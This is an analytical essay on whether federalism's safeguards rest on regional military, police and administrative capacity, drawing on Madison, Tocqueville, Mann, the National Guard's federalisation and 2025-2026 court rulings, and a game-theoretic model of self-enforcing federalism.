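# Whether federal safeguards depend on the regions' own force, police and administration

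## What it means for regions to hold force, police and administration of their own

A federation, such as India, is a state whose constitution divides authority between one government for the whole territory and several governments for its parts. Neither level can change that division alone, and both act on citizens directly. The centre is the government of the whole, such as the United States federal government. A subunit is any part with a government of its own, such as Bavaria, whether it is called a state, province, canton or Land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) contrasts a federation with a confederation, where the centre is weaker, typically binds the member governments but not their citizens, and often has to let members leave. The American states formed a confederation until 1787 and the Swiss cantons until 1847. The European Union is a confederation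 with several features of a federation.

The capacity claim holds that divided authority lasts only while subunits command people who can use force and have the officials, offices and records needed to carry out laws. The central government usually has the larger army and budget, and its own court often settles disputes about who may do what, so a constitution on paper does not keep it within its limits. James Madison gave a version of the capacity claim in 1788, when he argued that the state militias would outmatch any army a federal government could raise.

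### Four kinds of capacity

A subunit can have some of these means without the others. Bavaria, for example, has its own police but no army. Armed force means soldiers who answer to the subunit's government, such as the army France has as a member country of the European Union. Police may arrest, search and keep order in daily life. Soldiers and police together make up coercive capacity. Civil administration consists of the officials who assess taxes, inspect buildings, run schools and count votes. Records are the files about people and property that those officials rely on, such as births, addresses, land titles and licences. Officials, offices and records together make up administrative capacity.

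Records should be treated separately because they are easy to copy. A central government that wants a police force has to recruit and pay one, but once it has a copy of a land register, it can do without the office that compiled it, at least until the entries go out of date.

In the United States, state and local governments hold most of this capacity. The legal scholars Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020) compiled the following figures in *Federalism for the Worst Case*. State and local police forces employed more than 1.1 million people in 2008, compared with about 120,000 full-time federal officers. The first figure includes civilian staff, so the gap in officers alone is smaller. The states had more than 11,600 trial and appeal judges in 2010, while the federal courts had 860 authorised judgeships. State prosecutors' offices had about 78,000 full-time staff in 2007, and federal ones had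 11,392. State and local governments also issue birth and death certificates and approve land use.

### Military power and infrastructural power

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished the kind of power a government gets from an army from the kind it gets from a tax office. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) began with Max Weber's definition of the state as a set of central institutions that makes binding rules for a territory and backs them with a monopoly of physical violence. He kept most of this definition but dropped the monopoly of violence because it tends to equate the state with military force. *The Sources of Social Power* also lists military and political power as separate sources of power, alongside ideological and economic power.

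Mann then divided state power into two kinds. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. He illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can have anyone at hand beheaded, though people out of her sight are fairly safe. Many emperors likewise had hardly any limits in principle but a short reach in practice. Modern democracies have little despotic power and much infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot kill or expropriate opponents, but the state taxes income at source, which according to Mann no state before about 1850 could do without the consent of the taxpayer or of neighbours and kin.

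Two of Mann's types of state bear on federations. His feudal state governs through infrastructure that magnates, clergy and towns provide and control. His imperial state has its own agents, but they need help from other groups to reach far into society. Mann was writing about states and the societies beneath them, but his scheme is still useful when stretched to cover federal centres and their subunits. A federal centre can look very strong in infrastructure and still resemble the feudal ruler in much of its domestic business, because other governments hire, pay and dismiss the people who do the work.

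Mann also listed techniques that extend a state's reach, such as literacy, coinage, standard weights and measures, and faster transport and communication. He argued that none of these belongs to the state alone, so an advance in them does not by itself shift the balance between state and society. The same should hold between levels of government. A telegraph line or a database is as useful in a regional capital as in the national one, and it shifts the balance only if one side gains more from it.

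Infrastructural power is usually milder than despotic power, but *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) warns that it can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime.

### Three versions of the capacity claim

Defenders of the capacity claim mean different things by it, and evidence that refutes one version may not refute another.

The strictest version is the necessity version, that divided authority cannot last without capacity in the subunits. Federations where the centre took over regional forces and offices before the subunits' authority shrank would support it. The order matters because a centre that has already won the political fight may well absorb the police as a last step, and then the loss of capacity is a result of the subunits' defeat rather than its cause. A federation whose subunits had no significant forces or offices for generations, but whose centre still respected their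 powers, would refute this version. A federation whose subunits had no soldiers but plenty of police and officials would refute only the part about soldiers.

The substitution version holds that regional capacity helps sustain federal safeguards, but that something else can do the same job, such as a trusted court or a party system that rewards restraint. If so, federations with weak subunits should survive where these substitutes are strong and fail where they are missing. If safeguards collapsed along with capacity even where courts and parties worked well, the necessity version would be closer to the truth. If capacity made no difference once courts and parties were taken into account, no version of the claim would be worth keeping. The substitution version is the easiest to rescue after the fact, so a fair test has to name the substitute beforehand. Otherwise, researchers could credit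 some institution for the survival of almost any federation.

The dependence version holds instead that subunits are protected because the centre needs them. Their power to refuse matters much more than their power to fight. Non-cooperation is a subunit's refusal to help carry out central law, without using force against it. In the United States, the constitutional anti-commandeering rule protects such refusals by barring the federal government from ordering states to enact or administer federal programmes. The centre can respond to non-cooperation with bypass, which means using its own officers, agencies or systems for work it once needed subunits to do.

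Central laws that failed because subunits withheld their help, with no threat of violence, would support the dependence version. So would a subunit that lost leverage after the centre bypassed it, even though its own police and offices stayed as large as before. The necessity version gives no reason to expect that loss. Evidence against the dependence version would be refusals that a centre overcame quickly and easily, refusals that worked only because armed men backed them, or subunits that kept their authority long after the centre stopped needing them.

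Federalism has other supports besides capacity, and they work differently. Courts declare what the centre may lawfully do, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that federal-level courts have often moved authority towards the centre. Seats in the central legislature give subunits a say in what it decides. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2017), in *Federalism, jurisdiction, and resistance*, recalls the legal scholar Herbert Wechsler's argument that this was protection enough in the United States, where voters choose senators and presidential electors state by state and the states draw the districts for the House of Representatives. Parties can weaken a subunit's defence, since politicians may care more for their party than for their level of government. But parties can also strengthen it, because, as Landau and colleagues point out, the party out of power in Washington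 will always govern a good number of states and has every reason to use them. Tax powers come closest to capacity, because a subunit with its own revenue can pay its own officials. Capacity differs from all these supports because it bears on whether the centre's decisions take effect, rather than on what the centre decides, what it may decide, or who pays.

### Tocqueville's restrained majority

In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville described the United States of the 1830s as two nearly independent governments, one inside the other. He wanted to know what kept American majorities from tyranny, since he thought they had the tastes of a despot and few formal limits. He distinguished centralised government, the power to decide major questions common to the whole country in one place, from centralised administration, the power to carry out those decisions from the same place. The United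 States had centralised government but almost no centralised administration.

The restraint follows from that gap. Tocqueville argued that when the central government issues a decree, it must leave the execution to local officials whom it often does not control and "cannot perpetually direct". Townships, municipal bodies and counties therefore act as "concealed break-waters". An oppressive law might pass, but local magistrates could apply it slowly, gently or hardly at all. In this account, nobody has to fight or even refuse openly, because the majority cannot attend to every detail everywhere at once. In modern terms, the government's monitoring cost, or what it must spend to learn what its officials, subunits or citizens are doing, is too high.

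This is an early form of the dependence version. Tocqueville added that the American people did not yet know what further resources "the art of government might furnish". The protection was therefore conditional, since it rested partly on a lack of technique and partly on a lack of desire, and either could change. He wrote that if a democratic republic took over a country that a single ruler had already accustomed to centralised administration, despotism there would be harder to bear than in any monarchy of Europe.

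Tocqueville's "break-waters" are mostly towns and counties, which state governments create and can overrule. His argument shows why local execution of laws restrains a distant majority, but it gives less reason to think that this restraint depends on the states themselves.

### Loyalty as the rival explanation

Jacob Levy's *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties* (2007) emphasizes citizens' attachment to their provinces. Many theories justify federalism by competition between regions, or by bringing decisions closer to the people, and both aims would be best served by many small, flexible units. Real provinces, however, are few, large, rigid, hard to abolish and often tied to an ethnic or cultural identity. Levy argues that these apparent defects make sense if federalism exists to offset a drift towards the centre, because provinces should then be stable and entrenched,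 and their citizens should feel attached to them. He finds this idea in Montesquieu, *The Federalist*, Constant, Acton and Tocqueville.

On this view, a province with a small police force and loyal residents is safer than one with a large administration that its residents don't care about. That seems plausible in open confrontations, when officials must choose whose orders to follow and voters must choose whom to punish. It explains less about the cases Tocqueville had in mind, where a magistrate enforces a law weakly and nobody's loyalty is tested.

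Loyalty and capacity are also hard to separate as explanations, because loyalty may itself grow out of administration. *The Federalist* No. 17 predicted that people would feel more affection for their state governments than for the federal one because the states ran the courts that people saw at work every day. If so, a centre that takes over the daily work will in time gain some of the affection too. Levy's later essay is consistent with this. In it, he says that units unable to govern on their own turn into "vestigial organs", and that units with no share in central power are too weak to defend themselves. He values states' ability to be oppositional and to give people who say no "a place to stand". Testing the two explanations would require regions that have loyalty without capacity, or capacity without loyalty.

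In *Federalism and the Old and New Liberalisms* (2006), Levy calls the liberal case for federalism contingent, and he does not treat federalism as good in itself. He has pointed out that two levels of government can oppress the same people at once, as happened to Black Americans through most of the Jim Crow era.

### The modern case for separate officials

Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman examine institutions in light of recent authoritarian takeovers. Elected leaders who turn authoritarian usually begin by gaining control of the judges, prosecutors, police and election officials who enforce the rules of politics, rather than by abolishing the constitution. In the United States, most of these people work for states and localities, and a president can neither appoint nor remove them, even in an emergency. A president with a friendly Congress could enlarge the Supreme Court or strip the civil service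 of its protections, but would have to win over fifty separate state systems one at a time.

Landau and colleagues argue that a bureaucracy is protected from capture when someone other than the central government hires and fires its officials. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that the federal bureaucracy's size makes it too unwieldy to capture. Landau and colleagues cite Turkey in response. Its central state was large and historically independent, yet the government dismissed around 150,000 officials within a year of the failed coup of 2016.

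They claim only that separate state officials slow a takeover, perhaps long enough for the opposition to regroup or for the leader to lose an election. A determined president with enough support would probably still succeed eventually. They also grant that the same independence protected Jim Crow and makes ordinary government clumsier.

Venezuela, one of Landau and colleagues' own cases, also shows that even a large local force needs something to keep the centre from abolishing it. After the coup attempt of 2002, Hugo Chávez moved to centralise policing. His government disbanded the Caracas metropolitan police, then the largest force in the country and under the command of an opposition mayor, and set up a national police. In the United States, legal limits provide part of the protection against such a move, along with habit and what they call the "enormous and wasteful expense" of duplicating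 state institutions. That expense could fall, which would weaken the protection.

### Why a world federation raises the stakes

Subunits in today's federations get some protection from the existence of other countries. A province in conflict with its centre can seek recognition, trade or weapons abroad, as the American colonies did in France. Its people and firms can leave the country. Foreign rivals also make the centre need its subunits, at least for taxes and recruits. A federation that covered the whole world would have none of these protections. But it would also have no foreign wars to justify emergency powers, which would be some advantage if infrastructural power is most open to abuse in wartime.

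Writers who planned large peace federations disagreed about how much power the members should keep, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main positions. Montesquieu let members of a confederate republic secede, and expected the others to intervene if power was abused in any one of them. Kant wanted a federation of free states with no state-like power over them. Rousseau, examining the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for Europe, thought that peace required a ban on secession and joint forces stronger than any single state. Under Rousseau's terms, no member could defeat the centre on its own, and none could leave. A member's safety would depend on whether the others came to its aid and on how much the centre needed that member's police and officials.

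## Madison's argument from state militias and what became of the militias

Critics of the proposed American constitution warned in 1787 and 1788 that the new federal government would one day raise an army and use it to destroy the states. Madison answered them in *Federalist, no. 46*, on 29 January 1788, by estimating how many soldiers each side could raise. He thought the danger far-fetched, since voters would have to elect traitors for years while the states kept supplying them with men and money. But for the sake of argument he assumed an army as large as the country could support and wholly devoted to the federal government.

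By the best estimates Madison knew, no country could keep a standing army larger than one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. For the United States that meant 25,000 to 30,000 men at most. A militia of nearly half a million citizens would oppose them, about 17 to 20 for each regular soldier, serving under officers from their own ranks and led by state governments they trusted. Madison's two fractions imply that a quarter of the population, or 625,000 to 750,000 men, could bear arms, so he was counting on at least two thirds of them to serve in the militia.

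Besides numbers, the militiamen needed weapons comparable to the army's to win such a war. This was plausible when a farmer's musket differed little from a soldier's, although few farmers owned cannon. They also needed state governments to command them. Madison remarked that European kings were afraid to arm their subjects. He was not certain that weapons alone would free those subjects, but he was sure they would succeed if they also had local governments to "direct the national force" and officers loyal to those governments. Dorf, in *Federalist 46 and the Second Amendment*, likewise reads the passage as about militias that states organise, rather than individuals with guns. Finally, the men had to be more loyal to their states than to the federal government, and the states had to side with one another.

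Madison's historical evidence, the recent victory over Britain, is weaker than he made it sound. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding the Creation of the U.S. Armed Forces* (2007) concludes that citizen-soldiers alone lacked the expertise to defeat a professional army. The regular Continental Army supplied that expertise and the staying power for a long war, but in the conflict Madison imagined, the militias would be fighting against the regular army.

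Madison treated fighting as a last resort. Earlier in *Federalist 46*, he predicted that unpopular federal measures would first meet refusals to cooperate and legal obstruction, and then a joint plan of resistance by all the states.

### Hamilton's version and the Anti-Federalist reply

Alexander Hamilton had made a similar argument a month earlier, in *Federalist* No. 28. He wrote that citizens who rise against a country's only government must do so without plan or organisation. State governments, he argued, could see the danger from a distance and already had the offices and public confidence needed to organise a defence. Hamilton thus relied on administrative capacity as well as weapons. He also expected the balance to last, because a country that grew rich enough to pay for a larger army would also have more people to resist it. This reasoning holds only if military strength depends mainly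 on the number of soldiers.

In *Federalist* No. 29, Hamilton argued that training every citizen properly would cost too much in lost work, so he preferred a smaller, well-drilled militia corps. He answered fears of federal control by saying that the states alone would appoint the militia's officers, which would always give them the greater influence over it. He mocked writers who imagined the federal government marching New Hampshire's militia to Georgia.

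The text of the constitution supported the case made by its opponents, who became known as the Anti-Federalists. It lets Congress organise, arm and discipline the militia, and call it out to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. The president commands any part of it in federal service. The states appoint the officers and train the men by rules that Congress sets, but they may not keep troops in peacetime without its consent. At Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788, Patrick Henry argued that Congress could ruin the militia by neglecting to arm it, leaving the states with a worthless right to appoint officers over unarmed and untrained men.

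This was a strong objection, because the federal government could lawfully summon the half million men in Madison's calculation. The Second Amendment, which declares a well-regulated militia necessary and protects the right to bear arms, did not remove the problem. According to the Heritage Foundation's *To Keep and Bear Arms*, satisfying the Anti-Federalists would have required amending the original constitution's division of military power, and nobody suggested the Second Amendment would do that.

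### The early union as an arms-control system

For about seventy years the union remained roughly as Madison had described it. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* notes that the standing forces were very small and that the state militias held most of the military power.

In *The Philadelphian system*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (1995) argues that the union of 1787 to 1861 was a distinct kind of political order, which he calls "negarchy". It is a middle way between anarchy, where no authority stands above the members, and hierarchy, where one authority rules them all. In his account, the union was not really a state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, but its members had too little autonomy for it to be a system of independent states. Deudney takes security to mean protection from despotism at home as well as from attack by other states, and argues that negarchy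 can provide both.

The constitution's military clauses fit this description, since they limited both levels of government and made it hard for either to build up forces without the other noticing. States could not keep armies or warships in peacetime without Congress's consent, so Virginia had no need to arm against Pennsylvania. Congress could fund an army for only two years at a time, and for any large campaign the president needed militiamen whose officers the states had chosen.

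Deudney grants that the system depended partly on its time and place, and that the Civil War ended it. The war was also the closest thing to a test of Madison's argument. Eleven states fought the federal government with large armies of their own and lost, mainly because the other states took the federal side and raised most of its regiments. By 1865 the Union had about a million men under arms, more than 4% of the loyal states' population. Madison had thought 1% was the most a country could support.

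### From militia to National Guard

The universal militia was in decline long before then. The Heritage Foundation's commentary on the Second Amendment recounts that most able-bodied men had once been liable for service, but this system fell into disuse and volunteer units replaced it. Many of these units were poorly prepared for the war with Spain in 1898, and Congress responded with the Militia Act of 1903. The act recognised them as the organised militia, or National Guard, and left all other men of military age in a reserve that existed mostly in name. Guard units received federal money and weapons, and in return they drilled to the Army's standards and accepted its inspections. The National Defense Act of 1916 added federal pay for drills. Under that act, states still appointed the officers, as Hamilton had promised, but could choose only people who met federal qualifications.

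The constitution allows Congress to call out the militia for three purposes, and fighting abroad is not one of them. Congress got around this limit in 1933 with dual enlistment. Since then, everyone who joins a state's National Guard has also joined the National Guard of the United States, a reserve of the federal armed forces. The president can therefore order Guard members to active duty as federal reservists, and their governor has no command over them until that duty ends.

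Governors kept a limited veto under a 1952 law that required their consent before the president could order Guard members to active duty outside an emergency. In the mid-1980s several governors used it, or threatened to, against training missions in Central America. Congress then barred governors from withholding consent over the location, purpose, type or schedule of a mission abroad. Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued, and in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990) the Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. Justice John Paul Stevens compared Guard members to people with a civilian hat, a militia hat and an army hat, who wear only one at a time. While they wear the army hat they are not part of the state militia, so the state's constitutional powers over its militia do not apply to them. Stevens noted that a state may still keep a separate defence force, which the president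 cannot call up. About twenty states do, but these forces are small and mostly handle disaster relief.

### Little Rock, 1957

The most famous dispute over command of the Guard began in September 1957, when Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas posted state Guard soldiers at Central High School in Little Rock. They turned away nine Black students whom a federal court had allowed to enrol. After a federal judge ordered him to stop obstructing the students, Faubus withdrew the soldiers, and a white mob gathered at the school. On 24 September President Dwight Eisenhower took the entire Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 men, into federal service. He also sent roughly 1,000 paratroopers of the 101st Airborne Division, who escorted the students inside. Guard soldiers later took over the escort, so within a month the same force had both blocked the students and protected them.

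Madison would have expected the Arkansas guardsmen to side with their governor, because they were local and so was the opposition to integration. Their obedience does not prove that they felt more loyal to Washington, since the paratroopers made defiance hopeless and refusing orders risked a court martial. But Eisenhower did not need to win them over, because dual enlistment had already settled whose orders they had to follow.

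### Madison's ratio with today's forces

The United States now has about 340 million people, 1.3 million active-duty military personnel and 430,000 members of the Army and Air National Guard. The result of Madison's calculation depends on whether the Guard is counted as a federal or a state force.

| Case | Forces of the states | Forces of the centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison's estimate, 1788 | Nearly 500,000 militiamen | 25,000 to 30,000 | 17 to 20 to 1 for the states |
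| Today, Guard under the governors | 430,000 | 1.3 million | 3 to 1 for the centre |
| Today, Guard under the president | Perhaps 15,000 in state defence forces | 1.73 million | More than 100 to 1 for the centre |

Counting federal reservists would shift both modern rows further towards the centre, while counting police would shift them towards the states. The states' 1.1 million police staff and the Guard together would slightly outnumber the active-duty military, although no police force has an armoured brigade. If the Guard went over to the president, the centre would outnumber the states' police by about 1.6 to 1.

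The federal army amounts to about 0.4 per cent of the population, less than half of Madison's peacetime limit. But the states' forces are now much smaller relative to the population. Madison's militia included between a sixth and a fifth of the population, which would be around 60 million people today, whereas the National Guard has about one person in 800. Federal law still classes most able-bodied men aged 17 to 45 as an "unorganised militia", but they have no units, officers or supplies, all of which Madison's argument depended on.

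Differences in weapons widen the gap. Dorf quotes the Supreme Court's concession in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) that perhaps no amount of small arms would help against modern bombers and tanks. The Guard does have tanks and fighter aircraft, but the federal government supplies them and pays for their upkeep.

The states have therefore been unable, realistically, to defeat the federal army for at least a century, yet they still tax, legislate, prosecute and run elections. This is strong evidence that federal safeguards don't require the states to have their own soldiers. It doesn't show whether the safeguards require police and officials, because the states kept both. Federal authority grew a great deal over the same period, but mainly through spending, regulation and court decisions, and it is hard to see how larger militias would have prevented that.

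### The Guard deployments of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 President Donald Trump took 4,000 members of California's National Guard into federal service over Governor Gavin Newsom's objection, after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. AP (2025) reported that no president had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission since 1965. Trump relied on a statute that allows the president to take the Guard into federal service during an invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. California sued, and on 12 June a district judge ordered Trump to return control of the troops to Newsom. A week later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that order in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). The troops stayed under federal command while the case continued.

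Trump used the same statute in Oregon and Illinois. On 4 October he called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard, and the next day he federalised Texas Guard members and sent them to Chicago. The governor of Texas supported sending them, but Illinois's governor objected, much like the scenario Hamilton had ridiculed, in which one state's soldiers are sent to another against its government's wishes. A district judge blocked the deployment within days.

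On 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court left that block in place in *Trump v. Illinois*. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, not civilian officers such as immigration agents. On that reading, a president can call up the Guard on this ground only if he is unable to execute the laws with the military. But the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids the military to execute the laws unless the constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. So the president probably needs authority to use regular troops for the task before he can claim that they are not enough. The government had identified no such authority. It argued that guarding federal staff and buildings does not count as executing the laws under the 1878 act, but then it could hardly count as that under the Guard statute either.

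Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025) gives the vote as 6 to 3. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, objecting that Illinois had given up this argument in the lower courts. He also found it odd that, on the majority's apparent reasoning, Guard members could arrest immigrants but could not protect the officers who do so. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds, but warned that the ruling might lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less.

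On 23 October 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld a preliminary injunction against the federalisation of California's National Guard. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, writes that the decision had little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months earlier, after the Supreme Court's ruling. It matters because the panel concluded that courts may review such call-ups and owe the president only limited deference, a question the Supreme Court had left open. The panel also defined "rebellion" narrowly. The California Governor's Office (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*, quotes its finding that Trump's claim of a rebellion was not even "a colorable assessment".

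The states won in court, and their success did not depend on Guard members refusing federal orders. That supports the substitution version of the capacity claim, since judges did what Madison had expected armed men to do. But the courts were slow, and in the meantime California's troops served under a president who probably had no right to command them. The remedy worked because he complied with the Supreme Court.

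Washington, D.C., where no governor commands the Guard, has fared worse than the states. Trump sent Guard troops there in August 2025, and their number peaked at about 5,000, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). A district judge found the deployment illegal in November 2025, but an appeals court let it continue, partly because the president may have a "unique power" over the Guard in the capital. The mission now runs until January 2029, and several states have filed briefs supporting it.

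A president could also deploy troops without the Guard statute in two ways described by Just Security, although in its view the Supreme Court's reasoning makes both harder. The president could send regular troops on a claim of inherent constitutional power, or invoke the Insurrection Act, which permits the use of regular troops or the Guard against insurrection and obstruction of federal law. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that courts must engage with the act's statutory history when deciding whether to defer to the president under it. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, considers the current laws outdated and open to abuse, and proposes a single statute with enforceable limits and judicial review.

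## Why states must resist together: a model of a federation that enforces itself

No higher authority could have forced the president to obey the courts over the National Guard. Federal rules therefore last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that each government has its own reasons to obey them. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) used game theory in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* to work out when governments have such reasons.

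The model starts from two dilemmas. A federation has to stop the centre from overwhelming the member states, and it has to stop the states from free-riding, which means enjoying a common defence or currency while others pay for it. Solving one problem makes the other worse, because a centre strong enough to punish a state for withholding its share is also strong enough to exploit that state, while limits that keep the centre harmless make it easier for states to free-ride.

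A handful of states might manage without a centre, since each could threaten to stop cooperating if another cheated. This gets harder as the number grows, because a state in a large union loses almost nothing by withholding its own contribution. So the states set up a centre to watch them and punish cheats, but the centre has its own interests.

### The rules of the game

The governments play the same round repeatedly. In each round, a state can contribute one unit to the centre, shirk by contributing nothing, or leave the union for good. Each shirker is detected with probability *q*, and all the governments learn of any detection. The centre then decides which states to fine and the amount *x* to spend on common goods for each state. Each unit it spends is worth θ units to the state, where θ is greater than 1 because some things, such as defence, are cheaper to provide together.

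The states choose the centre's power, *z*, when they found the union. More power makes common goods more productive, so θ rises with *z*. For example, a centre that can call up the state militias can defend the union better. But more power also raises *c(z)*, the cost of leaving, since the centre can use those militias against a state that secedes. The fine, *f*, is fixed in the 1997 paper, but de Figueiredo and Weingast suggest letting it grow with central power, which makes it *f(z)*.

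A state that contributes ends the round with θ*x* − 1. A state that shirks receives the same goods and pays the fine only if it is unlucky, so on average it ends with θ*x* − *f(z)q*. Contributing is the better choice when

*f(z)q* > 1.

The fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed what the state saves by not paying. If the centre detects a quarter of shirkers, the fine must be more than 4 times that saving. If it detects 80 per cent of them, a fine of just over 1.25 times the saving is enough.

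| Chance of detection (*q*) | To enforce a demand of 1, the fine must exceed | With a fine of 4, the centre can enforce demands up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 3.2 |

Better monitoring thus allows a weaker centre to hold the union together. If states had reliable accounts of who had paid, the penalty their centre could impose could be less than a third of what they would otherwise need.

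The table's last column is an inference from the condition, not a result in the paper, which fixes every contribution at one unit. If the centre could instead demand any amount *d*, states would pay as long as *f(z)q* was greater than *d*. A centre that kept its fine at 4 while detection improved from 25 to 80 per cent could then enforce demands more than three times as large, without any new legal power to punish. Because the states could leave, the centre could exploit this advantage only if they would lose a lot by leaving.

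### Break-up, cooperation and extraction

When *f(z)q* is below 1, every state shirks. The centre runs out of money and the union breaks up.

When the condition holds, the outcome depends on how much the centre gives back. If a state can leave without penalty, it stays as long as θ*x* is at least 1, so that it gets back at least what it pays. The centre must also prefer a steady income to seizing everything once. That depends on δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a government values the next round compared with this one. If the centre keeps the bargain, it earns 1 − *x* from each state in every round, which is worth (1 − *x*)/(1 − δ) in total. If it seizes everything, it gets 1 from each state now and nothing afterwards. It therefore keeps the bargain only if *x* is no greater than δ.

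Suppose that θ is 2 and δ is 0.9. Any *x* between 0.5 and 0.9 can then last. The states do best at 0.9, where they get goods worth 1.8 for every unit they pay. At 0.5 they only break even, and the centre keeps half of what they pay.

Exit costs lower the whole range. If leaving costs 2, a state will accept an *x* of 0.4 and lose 0.2 in every round, because those losses add up to exactly the cost of leaving. The best lasting offer also falls, from 0.9 to 0.72, because the model assumes that a departing state pays its exit cost to the centre, which therefore loses less when a state leaves. If leaving costs 5, the best lasting offer is 0.45, which is worth only 0.9 to the state. A state that foresaw this would never join, but one that had already joined could be stuck.

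The centre can also give the least to the states that would lose the most by leaving. De Figueiredo and Weingast suggest that small states such as Montana and Rhode Island might subsidise the centre more than California and New York do, though they admit this oversimplifies.

### Why a written constitution helps

Since many divisions of the gains can last, the states need to agree on which one to defend. If one state objects when *x* falls below 0.8 and another only when it falls below 0.6, the centre can lower *x* to 0.6 before both object. In the model, the states vote on a common trigger point before the first round and choose the highest *x* that the centre will accept. A constitution sets a common trigger point by describing in advance what counts as a breach. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo, 2005), the published version of the argument, describes constitutions as "coordinating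 devices or focal solutions". A clear limit on central power can therefore be useful even where no court can enforce it, because each state knows that the others can recognise the same violation.

The states need a similar agreement about fines. The centre keeps the fines it collects, so it is tempted to fine states that have contributed in full. In the model, the states deter this by all refusing to contribute if the centre fines a state that hasn't been caught shirking. This works because every government sees the same evidence. If the centre alone ran the monitoring, the other states could not tell a deserved fine from extortion.

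Stability also depends on such shared knowledge in a rival model by Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, where the centre is one more player that may break the rules. Full compliance can last if all the governments can see what the others do. But once luck also affects results, they cannot be sure whether a bad outcome came from cheating or chance, and instability returns even if every region wants the same things. Monitoring should therefore make a federation more stable if it lets the states watch the centre as well, but it would mostly improve the centre's bargaining position if it only lets the centre watch the states.

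### The Articles of Confederation, the Sedition Act and China after Mao

The Articles of Confederation, which governed the American union from 1781 to 1789, illustrate break-up through weakness. Congress could vote for an army but had to ask the states for the money, and many refused. It was clear which states had not paid, so *q* was high, but the fine was close to zero because Congress could not act on what it knew. According to de Figueiredo and Weingast, supporters of a stronger union tried three times in the 1780s to give Congress the power to tax, and failed each time. A single state could block the change, and opponents saw no way to keep a limited taxing power limited. The constitution of 1787 set *z* at a middle value. It let the centre tax, but listed its powers and gave the states seats in the Senate.

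De Figueiredo and Weingast use the reaction to the Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798 as their example of states and citizens enforcing such limits. President John Adams's administration used the Sedition Act to jail newspaper editors who supported the opposition. Voters removed Adams in 1800, and Thomas Jefferson's party then held power for more than twenty years. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that politicians respected the limits for a generation because they had seen what happened to those who broke them.

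The case fits the model less well than this suggests. Jefferson and Madison had secretly drafted protests for the legislatures of Kentucky and Virginia, but no other state joined in, and several northern legislatures condemned them. The successful coordination came from a political party. State governments contributed, since legislatures still chose the presidential electors in most states, but they did so by voting rather than by withholding anything from the central government.

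China under Deng Xiaoping is an example of a central government that limited its own power. It is not a federation in the usual sense, since Beijing can take back whatever powers it gives the provinces, but de Figueiredo and Weingast treat its reforms as federalism designed from the top. After Mao's death, Beijing let local governments collect the taxes, pass on an agreed amount and keep the rest. It also gradually dismantled the planning and spying apparatus it had used to learn what localities and firms produced. In the model's terms, it lowered *q* on purpose, which gave firms and local officials more reason to build up wealth because Beijing could not easily find and take it.

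After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Premier Li Peng tried to end the provinces' fiscal autonomy. Mao had done something similar twice. This time the governor of Guangdong refused, and so many other governors sided with him that Li backed down. The paper counts this as joint resistance. But the victory lasted only about five years. The provinces had been able to refuse because they collected the money, so in 1994 Beijing bypassed them by setting up its own tax offices across the country. It also introduced a new tax system, which it had negotiated province by province. The centre's share of government revenue rose from about 22 per cent to about 56 per cent in a year.

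### When the centre favours some states

The model's most optimistic assumption is that states which vote for a trigger point will act together when the centre crosses it. A centre can exploit one state and share the proceeds with another. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 2014, first printed in 1997) treats restraining a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens whose differences make it hard to solve without some central device.

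Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested Weingast's version of the problem on students playing for money. A leader could take 6 units from one of two players. Half was lost, the leader kept 2 units, and the other player received 1. The theft failed only if both players paid to challenge it, so the favoured player did better by not challenging it, and the victim then had no reason to resist alone.

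When players changed partners every round and could not communicate, leaders exploited at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time. Exploitation fell to between 67 and 88 per cent when groups played together repeatedly, depending on how long they stayed together. This only partly supported Weingast's argument that repeated play would help the victims cooperate. Leaders also learned from experience. In one set of eight-round games, Cason and Mui found nine in which exploitation persisted and only the favoured player had resisted at the start. In eight of them, the leader made that player the next victim.

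Secrecy and private messages worked better. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent. When players could privately signal their intentions, they resisted together about half the time or more if both signalled willingness, but almost never if the favoured player did not. In the longest games, exploitation fell below 45 per cent when players could send messages. A follow-up study, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), found the same rates of resistance and exploitation when groups made the decisions. Group decisions are a little closer to how governments behave, although a state government also has voters, a party and a much longer memory.

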